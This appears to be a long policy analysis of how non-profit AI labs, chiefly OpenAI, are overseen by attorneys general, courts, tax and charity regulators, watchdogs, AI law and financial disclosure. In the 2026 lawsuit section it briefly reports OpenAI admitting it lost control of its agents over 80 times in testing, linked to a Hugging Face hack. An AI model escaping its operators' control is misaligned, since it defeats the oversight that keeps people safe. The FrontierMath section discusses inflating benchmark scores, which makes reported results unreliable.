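More than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to halt the conversion. They put the charitable assets at stake at up to $300 billion, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* sets out their legal argument, citing a 1967 Californian case, *Lynch v. Spilman*, for the rule that everything a charitable non-profit owns belongs to its charitable purposes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition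 for Attorney General Action* (2025) objected that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end non-profit control.

Delaware credits that reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have an interest in saying so, but 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer critical of the original plan, also describes the two states as having blocked that plan.

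In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT. They told the directors that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" (quoted in MLex, 2025). For an ordinary company, an unsafe product is mainly a matter for consumer law and injury claims. The two states were claiming that charity law also covers product safety at OpenAI, which would give them a say over its products that they do not have over Google's.

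#### The oversight terms

Both states announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object to the revised plan. Besides the provisions on control and safety, the memorandum gives California several ways to supervise OpenAI:

- Members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
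- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, and the Foundation pays reasonable costs.
- The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes.

The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. If the Foundation asked to give up some of its special shares and left out the valuation, the period would not begin. Once it does, though, three weeks is a short time to value a very large company and prepare a lawsuit. The notice also doesn't give California a veto, so if the state objected to the change, it would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

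The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms. Its strongest means of enforcement is that California's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given accurate and complete information. If that information turned out to be false, the state could reopen the matter, but the recapitalization would be very hard to reverse after investors had bought and sold shares for years.

#### Why the states negotiated

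The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents the result as a set of concessions won through "extensive negotiations". It does not fully explain why Bonta chose a deal over a lawsuit, but some of the reasons are fairly easy to infer.

OpenAI had to finish its restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Each month of review therefore put more pressure on OpenAI than on the states.

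A lawsuit was also risky. In March 2025 a federal judge called it "a toss-up" whether Elon Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. The states had a better argument than Musk, since they could rely on OpenAI's founding certificate instead of a donor's emails. But they would still have had to value rights that no one had ever sold, with investors claiming some of the same assets. And a court that blocked the deal would probably not have created a safety committee or a right to attend board meetings.

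California also had its own interest. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and mentions the jobs and tax revenue it will bring, benefits that do little for "all of humanity". The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) notes that the approval followed "a heavy lobbying campaign". Orson Aguilar of the non-profit LatinoProsperity told CalMatters that the company's influence over the charity had not meaningfully changed.

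Aguilar's criticism goes too far, because the first plan would have removed all of the non-profit's control. Bonta and Jennings probably got more than a court would have given them. The deal's weakness is that they used up their best leverage, OpenAI's deadline, in 2025, and the supervision that remains is much milder.

#### The 2026 investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving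 its AI models*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI did admit during the state's inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

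The complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants, but the laws cited on its first page are California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The state could bring the same claims against a company that no charity controls. To prove a breach of charitable duty, it would have to show what individual directors knew and decided, and the business judgment rule would protect many of their decisions. That may be why the state used these statutes instead, though it has not said so.

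The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate. Counting every misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. Either way, the proposed changes to OpenAI's testing probably matter more than the penalties.

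OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit reflects poorly on the supervision agreed in 2025. Under the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give California timely information about its operations ahead of the regular meetings. Either OpenAI did not raise the incidents at those meetings, or what it shared fell well short of what the state wanted.

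Other states are also relying on consumer law. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by 42 attorneys general into matters such as advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. Most of those states have no special authority over OpenAI as a charity, and they do not need it to investigate these matters.

### Donors and founders

A donor to a charity normally cannot sue over how the charity uses the money. The gift is complete, and the attorney general becomes responsible for enforcement. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court applied this rule to the Carl J. Herzog Foundation, which had paid for scholarships in medical fields at the University of Bridgeport. The foundation alleged that the university had closed its nursing school and merged the money into its general funds. The court held that the foundation could not sue because it had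 not reserved the right to.

Donors can avoid this problem by including in the gift agreement a condition, a reporting duty or a right to take the money back. Some courts are also more willing to let donors or their estates sue. In 2001 a New York appeals court let the widow of R. Brinkley Smithers sue a hospital on behalf of his estate over his $10 million gift for treating alcoholism. In California, the attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, so a public official still decides which cases go ahead.

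The usual defence of the rule is that without it, any unhappy donor could sue a charity, including donors with private motives. Donors have also given the money up, and may have taken a tax deduction for doing so. The drawback is that if the attorney general does nothing, no one else may be able to act.

#### Musk's claims

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that binds property to a stated purpose. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. If he was right, he was more than an ordinary donor, and Altman and Brockman could have broken the trust by using it to build a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

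Musk also tried to bring California into his lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), and in April 2025 his office refused to join on Musk's side. Tong reported that the office doubted the suit served the public and suspected Musk of wanting OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

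Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025. She wrote that the emails between the founders were "highly suggestive" but did not show that Musk was likely enough to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that if a trust did exist, the balance would favour stopping the conversion. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, gave Fortune (2025) the more traditional view that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a non-profit from converting.

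In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's case against OpenAI to trial. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk lost his standing to sue by giving through an intermediary (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The ruling could help other large donors, who often give through funds that manage donations for them.

#### The verdict

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and claimed that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders commit the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

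On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). According to the Daily Journal, the remedies phase had already begun, and Musk's first expert was an hour into tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted.

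Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

The deadline for suing is a serious problem for donors to a lab that changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of commercial activity may have no harm to prove, since charities are allowed to own businesses, but one who waits until the change is unmistakable may find that the deadline passed years earlier. California's attorney general has up to ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, which makes it easier to challenge a gradual change.

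The verdict did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI's leaders breached it. OpenAI's lawyer called the ruling on timing substantive because it implied that Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. That is a fair point about Musk, but it does not show that OpenAI kept to its purpose.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when he should have known was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, an account of the dispute that summer, reports an appeal only in a separate trade secrets case that his company xAI brought.

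Although Musk lost, his lawsuit made public the sworn testimony about the 2023 board crisis and details of OpenAI leaders' investments, including Brockman's disclosure that his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Attorneys general and journalists can use this information.

### Tax authorities

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can act against a charity that lets insiders profit from its assets or works mainly for private interests. The IRS's strongest remedy is to revoke the charity's tax exemption. This is a clumsy way to protect a lab's purpose, because it takes money from the charity and may not penalize the directors responsible.

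Since 1996 the IRS has also been able to tax the insiders themselves. If a lab pays $3 million for servers worth $2 million to a company that one of its directors owns, the director must return the extra $1 million and pay a tax of 25 percent of it, or $250,000. A director who does not return the money owes a further 200 percent, or $2 million. The same law covers excessive pay.

The IRS has had trouble using this power in conversions, where the value of the assets is usually in dispute. In 1995 the Caracci family of Mississippi moved three non-profit home nursing agencies into companies the family owned. The Tax Court found that the family had gained about $5 million, but in 2006 an appeals court threw out the IRS's whole claim because of faults in the valuation.

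The IRS also decides which organizations get a tax exemption. In 2014 it refused one to the Yorba Foundation, a developer of free software, partly because anyone could use the programs for any purpose, including business. Ai2's models are also open to commercial users. A lab can reduce the risk of refusal by showing that its releases serve research or education, which is fairly easy for most labs that publish papers and training data.

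Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a charity, but confidentiality rules stop the agency from telling the person who complained what it did. The public therefore cannot know whether the IRS is examining OpenAI.

In Germany the tax office has a larger role, because ordinary associations such as LAION have no dedicated charity regulator. The tax office periodically reviews their public-benefit status and can withdraw it. The campaign group Attac lost its status after Germany's highest tax court ruled in 2019 that it was pursuing political aims of its own. A lab that moved from research into political campaigning could also lose its status.

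### Charity regulators and state funders

England and Wales have a specialised regulator, the Charity Commission, which acts under the Charities Act 2011. It can open a statutory inquiry, demand documents, freeze bank accounts, suspend or remove trustees, and appoint a manager to run a charity temporarily. It can do most of this without a court order. It normally leaves the choice between lawful strategies to the trustees.

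In December 2024, more than 90 staff at the Alan Turing Institute signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leadership. The institute was closing or merging research projects and preparing to cut jobs, and staff doubted that its leaders had a convincing plan.

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute demanding that it put defence and national security at the centre of its work. He also wanted new leadership and said the government might review the institute's funding, which included £100 million over five years. His department could not dismiss a trustee or the chief executive, but the institute would have struggled to survive without that money.

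In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the leadership of misusing public money and presiding over a toxic culture, and the board of failing in its duties. They warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The commission said it was assessing the complaint to see whether it had a role, and that it had not decided on a formal investigation.

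The minister's letter had faster results. The institute promised to do more on defence and national security, and on 4 September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced she would leave. The board's chair, Doug Gurr, stayed. The staff complaint may have contributed to Innes's departure, but Kyle had asked for new leadership before the complaint became public.

Kyle had a reasonable case, since taxpayers provide most of the institute's money and a government can decide what research it wants to buy. But a British charity's trustees must be independent of the state. The Charity Commission's guidance allows a charity to carry out government policy only if the trustees judge that this serves the charity's purposes. It is hard to say how free the trustees' judgement is when refusing could close the institute.

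The staff complaint and the ministerial demand were directed at the same people, but the staff wanted a well-run institute with a wide range of research, while the minister wanted a narrower range. A change of chief executive met the minister's demand more fully than the staff's.

### Watchdog coalitions

Outside groups such as Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits, have no legal power over OpenAI. They can't subpoena documents, attend board meetings or sue to enforce the memorandum, which has only two parties. They compare filings with the agreements, publish the results and send complaints to officials who can act.

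The campaigns have had mixed results. They helped keep the issue in public view, and the April 2025 petition came shortly before OpenAI abandoned its first plan. But two state reviews were already under way, so it is impossible to tell how much the petition contributed to that decision. EyesOnOpenAI's main demand, a transfer of the charity's assets to an independent non-profit, was not met.

According to the Economic Security Project, in 2026 the coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether its governance prevents conflicts of interest. Both requests are sensible, especially the first, because once public investors own shares, correcting an unfair split would take value from people who had no part in the original deal.

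The groups' reviews need checking too. The *OpenAI Report Card* finds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, which is relevant to how it carries out its mission. But it also wrongly states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee properly. The closest provision gives the Foundation a right to services from the company, but sets no minimum.

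Mistakes like this make it easier for OpenAI to dismiss better-founded criticism. Still, the coalitions are the only groups that regularly check in public which promises OpenAI has kept. California's lawyers may be making the same checks, but they do not publish a yearly account of them.

### What AI law adds

AI laws apply to what an organisation develops or supplies, mostly regardless of whether it has shareholders. They also set more specific duties than charity law. The two most relevant are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. Both use the number of calculations used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be.

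| Training operations | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Above 10²³ | EU: the usual starting point for a "general-purpose" model, with duties on documentation and copyright |
| Above 10²⁵ | EU: presumed "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| Above 10²⁶ | California: a report on each new model, reporting of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers |
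| Above 10²⁶, with annual revenue above $500 million | California: also a published safety framework that the developer must follow, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

The California figures come from SB 53 as the governor signed it in September 2025. OpenAI has since asked him to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

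#### Where non-profit labs fall

Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, for example, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would need nearly nine times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and nearly 90 times as much to reach the one in California's SB 53, so SB 53 places no duties on Ai2 for this model.

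Having a non-profit parent does not exempt OpenAI from the duties SB 53 places on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law counts the combined revenue of organisations under common control, and the company alone earns far more than that.

The revenue test is less clear for a lab funded by donations, because SB 53 refers to "gross revenues" without specifying whether donations count. An American charity reports donations as revenue on its tax return, which supports counting them, but a lawyer could argue that the term means sales. Suppose a donor gave a new lab $2 billion and the lab trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If donations did not count, the lab would have to report on the model and on critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. It would also not face the law's financial penalties, which apply only to large developers.

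The EU AI Act's research exemption covers a model only if it is developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. A model that METR built to test its own methods would probably qualify. OLMo probably does not, because Ai2 lets anyone use it, including businesses. Releasing a model for free does not by itself exempt it from the Act.

Ai2 can use a separate exemption for open-source models if it publishes the weights, information about the design and instructions for use under a free licence, and does not charge for the model. It then does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk.

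Dataset suppliers are mostly outside both laws. Publishing data that others use for training does not make LAION or Common Crawl a model developer, though copyright and privacy law still apply to them.

#### The case for the exemptions

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small lab as for a large one. If a safety framework and its legal review cost $2 million a year, a lab with a $40 million budget would spend 5 percent of its budget on them, while a company with OpenAI's revenue would spend 0.004 percent of its revenue. Applying every duty to every lab would probably reduce the number of small labs, which do much of the work that lets outsiders check the large companies' claims.

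Open developers have also published much of what the documentation rules require. Anyone can examine OLMo's training data, so a confidential file on it is less useful. And a model trained with a hundredth of the leading companies' compute is usually much less able to do serious harm.

#### The gap they leave

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers learn to get more from the same number of operations, so a model below a fixed threshold can do things that once required a model above it. A small lab can also train a powerful open-weight model a little further. In the EU, the lab normally takes on the original developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

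Releasing a model's weights helps outsiders find problems, but a non-profit cannot recall the weights afterwards, and the people who downloaded them may be anywhere. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a dangerous model the same day. The documentation exemption therefore applies to the kind of release that is hardest to correct.

Charity law does little to close this gap. An attorney general could argue that a reckless release breaches a lab's purpose, as Bonta and Jennings did with ChatGPT, but directors who took advice and discussed the risks would have a strong defence. Amending SB 53 to count donations as revenue, and to apply its penalties to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, could narrow the gap with a modest added burden. Labs as small as Ai2 would still have no duties under the law, but a rich donor could no longer fund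 a frontier model free of its main duties.

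## What non-profit labs disclose

Attorneys general, donors and campaigners can hold a lab to its purpose only if they know what it is doing. Disclosure covers both the organisation (its finances, pay, board, funders and conflicts of interest) and its research (the data, methods and test results behind a model or paper).

A lab that is open about its data may disclose little about its finances, and vice versa. LAION lets anyone inspect its lists of images, but German law does not require it to publish accounts. The OpenAI Foundation files a long public tax return, while the company it controls reveals little about its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI developers on what they publish about their models. OpenAI scored zero on the first item in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, how the developer acquires data.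 It had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users.

### What a Form 990 contains

Most American charities with receipts of at least $200,000 a year, or assets of at least $500,000, must file the full Form 990. Smaller ones can file a shorter version. The full form covers:

- income, spending, assets and debts
- the directors, officers and best-paid staff, and what they earn from the charity and related organisations
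- the names of American organisations that received grants of more than $5,000
- business dealings between the charity and its insiders
- whether the charity has written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing
- the charity's own description of its work.

The form appears months after the year it covers. A charity whose year ends in December has until 15 May to file and can get another six months. Altman signed OpenAI's return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, the last day of that extension, so the public waited more than 22 months to learn about a payment made in January 2024. A charity must give a copy of its return to anyone who asks, but it doesn't have to advertise this. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page had news of its programmes but no link to a return.

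Some of what the form omits matters a great deal for AI labs. A publicly supported charity can remove donors' names from the public copy. It also leaves donated services and free use of equipment out of its revenue, so a lab that trains a model on a company's donated computers may look much poorer than it is. The form does not include board minutes or reasons for decisions. It lists companies the charity controls, with a few summary figures, but does not include their accounts.

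### Reading the OpenAI Foundation's returns

OpenAI's non-profit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News. Its expenses fell 94 percent because OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary and moved most of its staff and spending there, not because it had cut its research. In 2023, when ChatGPT already had many millions of users, the non-profit reported expenses of $2.9 million.

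The move also took most researchers' pay out of public view. OpenAI's return for 2016 had shown that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists a single employee, whom the charity paid $12,933.

Related organisations paid the OpenAI non-profit's current and former directors and officers another $1.55 million. D'Angelo, Taylor and Sue Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 this way, so their fees came from the business side they were overseeing. Fees of that size probably mean little to someone as rich as Taylor. The return lists eight of the nine directors as independent, which is consistent with the tax definition, because reasonable fees for board service do not disqualify a director. It also reports that the outside directors worked about five hours a week.

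The pay figures can be misleading. Related organisations paid Brockman $240,176 in 2024, but the return leaves out his stake in OpenAI, which he later valued in court at about $30 billion. The form counts pay reported for tax that year, not shares a person already owns.

The section on insiders' business dealings has a similar gap. OpenAI answered that the charity had done no business with its directors or their companies. That answer may be accurate, because the question covers only the charity's own dealings, and the Cerebras contract that later caused concern was with the company.

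The return describes some of the company's work, but only as achievements. It mentions the video model Sora and a free reasoning model, but not their costs or any problems they caused. It also calls the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "independent", although Altman was a member at first. OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed its financial statements, but that nobody had audited them.

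Donors are hard to identify, even by inference from the tax return. The non-profit received about $5 million in gifts in 2023. To qualify as publicly supported, it had to subtract any amount a private donor gave above 2 percent of its total support over five years, a limit of about $177,000. It subtracted nothing, so either many people gave fairly small amounts, or the big gifts came from other public charities or governments, which are exempt from the limit. The second explanation seems more likely, but the return does not confirm it.

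#### The return for 2025

The 2025 return is the first since the recapitalization. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures from a New York Times report of 1 December 2026. They look very different from the year before:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in the company at year-end | $0 | about $140.2 billion |
| Rights to more shares at year-end | $0 | about $26.8 billion |
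| Grants during the year | $7.6 million | about $41 million |

OpenAI's non-profit shows that a balance sheet is a poor guide to control. It controlled the company's business in both 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2024 it reported total assets of $14.7 million and entered nothing for investments, so its control of one of the world's most valuable start-ups did not appear on the balance sheet. Its total assets for 2025 were more than 11,000 times as large, but its power did not grow in proportion, and that year it gave up most of its direct authority over the company's managers.

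It is also a poor guide to how much the Foundation can spend. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that much of the Foundation's wealth is a stake in the company rather than cash for grants. The $140.2 billion depends on what investors would pay for OpenAI's shares. The $26.8 billion is even less certain because it is presumably the value of the warrant, which may never pay out.

The Foundation's grants equaled about 0.025 percent of its assets, or 25 cents for every $1,000. Its giving was still small relative to its assets, but it had held its new shares for only nine weeks when 2025 ended, so the ratio is not a fair measure of how generous it had chosen to be. It began the year with about $14 million, so most of the money for its grants must have arrived during the year.

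The list of recipients is more informative, because readers can use it to judge how closely the grants relate to making sure that AGI benefits humanity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported grants to 208 organisations, for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. The form does not show whether a grant achieved anything. For example, according to Observer, OpenAI gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, since disbanded.

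Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thought it was equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity. Tax forms are not designed to measure that, and are mainly useful for showing changes over time. Fortune (2026) could trace how OpenAI reworded its mission only because the charity had to describe it every year.

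### What other labs' accounts leave out

Ai2, EleutherAI and METR are also American charities, so their returns have many of the same gaps. European labs follow different rules.

| Lab | Yearly accounts open to the public | Important things they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Form 990 | What each model cost to develop |
| EleutherAI | Form 990 | Value of volunteers' work and donated computing time |
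| METR | Form 990 | Value of free access to companies' models |
| Alan Turing Institute | Audited accounts and a trustees' report | Exact pay of most senior staff, which appears in bands |
| LAION | None required by law | Income, spending, pay and funders |

The omission is most serious for METR, which takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for free access. Readers have to learn about this dependence from METR's own statements.

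EleutherAI's omission could lead another lab to badly underestimate what it would take to copy a model trained mostly with volunteers and donated computers, because the lab that trained it might report very little spending.

A young lab may not file its own return if it is still a project of another organization. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, and Epoch AI spent its first years under Rethink Priorities, a larger research charity. The host includes such a project's money in its own accounts, usually mixed with that of other projects.

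Readers can learn more about how a charity is run from British accounts. The Turing Institute's trustees have to describe its risks, reserves and plans, and an auditor has to check the figures. In Germany, LAION's board reports to its members and the tax office, but neither has to publish the accounts. The country's public register of organisations that can receive tax-deductible gifts lists their names and purposes but not their finances.

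### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Even complete accounts would not have revealed the best-known conflict of interest at a non-profit AI lab. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the test's hundreds of original problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent.

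On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved about 25 percent of the problems. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. In January 2025, a writer on the forum LessWrong complained that many contributors had not known who was paying. Carina Hong, then a graduate student at Stanford, reported that six of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI would get exclusive access. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

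Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, answered that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI lab was providing funding, and had not named the lab.

Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but about 50, which Epoch was holding back. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material.

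There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model on the same 250 problems and announces the best result. Each version really solves 20 percent of such problems, but chance alone moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 24 percent on average.

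Held-back problems help detect this, but a set of 50 can reveal only a large distortion. A model with a true solve rate of 20 percent could easily score anywhere from 10 to 30 percent on such a set by chance.

In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had reported in December. The gap is weak evidence of any misuse, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had presented in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. The harm from the secrecy came earlier, when mathematicians made their decision without knowing a fact that mattered to it and readers of the 25 percent figure did not know for a time who had paid for the test.

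Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and which problems OpenAI can see. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start. When it added a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and withheld the solutions to 20 of them from the company. These are improvements, though OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors on the problems it owns.

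A Form 990 would not have helped the mathematicians who contributed, because Epoch's host would have reported OpenAI's payment as part of a total, without naming the customer, and probably long after they had finished. An evaluator has to disclose this kind of interest to the people affected before they agree to take part.

#### Terms for newer evaluations

OpenAI has since become more open about its arrangements with evaluators. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements that let four outside groups, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for publishing the results.

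The contracts still limit what readers will see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are much better than a ban on naming the client, because readers will at least know that evidence is missing.

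### OpenAI's annual mission report

Under paragraph 17 of the 2025 memorandum with California, OpenAI's company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report only every two years and does not require them to make the report public.

Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published no such report by early September 2026. OpenAI appears not to have published one by early December either, more than a month after the first anniversary of the recapitalization. This may not yet be a breach, since the memorandum sets no clear date and a company could reasonably finish its first year before reporting on it. That excuse will get weaker the longer OpenAI waits, especially if it sells shares to the public before publishing the report.

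The duty is also loose about content. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about its effects on society. OpenAI could satisfy the memorandum's wording with a collection of pleasant stories about customers and grants. To prevent this, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics it wanted the report to cover:

- what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, with the wording of the relevant contract
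- when the SSC has delayed models or required safeguards, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
- how much money, staff and model access the committee gets, in figures that readers can compare from year to year
- what the committee knew about the security failures before the Hugging Face attack, and what it did
- how people who sit on both boards handle conflicts, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers
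- how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a competitor that is close to AGI
- whether the Foundation's powers will survive a share listing
- which directors the company considers independent, and by what standard.

Most of this information would take little work to provide and would reveal nothing useful to a hacker or a competitor. The committee's record is the hardest to disclose, because staff might become reluctant to bring the committee bad news if every question its members asked became public. But after releasing a delayed model, OpenAI could name it, say how long the delay lasted and describe the reason in general terms.

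OpenAI's planned listing may force it to disclose more about conflicts of interest than charity law has. US public companies must describe large dealings with their directors and report top executives' pay in both shares and cash. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to examine Altman's business interests before the listing. The disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, though, and a prospectus could satisfy them without explaining whether OpenAI's products benefit anyone else.

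### What disclosure costs and what can stay private

Preparing accounts takes a much larger share of a small lab's budget than of a large one's. OpenAI's non-profit reported $75,163 in accounting fees for 2024, a simple year in which it mainly held cash and made grants. The same fees would be 5 percent of a $1.5 million annual budget, not counting the cost of any audit. The people who run a small lab's research may also be the only ones available to answer questions about its accounts.

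Donors have good reasons to want privacy, beyond avoiding embarrassment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential documents online. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit critics during the litigation over its restructuring, and several of them said it had demanded information about their funders. Donors who expect such demands might not give to critics at all.

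The argument for anonymity is much weaker when the donor has an interest in the lab's results. A private person who gives $5,000 to EleutherAI is unlikely to influence a paper, but an AI company that pays for a test of its own model might. Readers need to know about that payment even if it had no effect.

Security is another good reason to withhold information, at least for a while. A lab that finds a flaw in widely used software should tell the people who can fix it before it tells everyone else. It can also keep some details from the public if it does give them to regulators. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to give regulators such details, but the company says it has worked constructively with the state to share information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

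Tests such as FrontierMath have to keep most of their problems secret, because developers could train on published problems and the scores would soon mean little. Epoch could have told its contributors from the start that OpenAI was paying and would see the answers, and still protected the problems just as well.

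## Funding and staff

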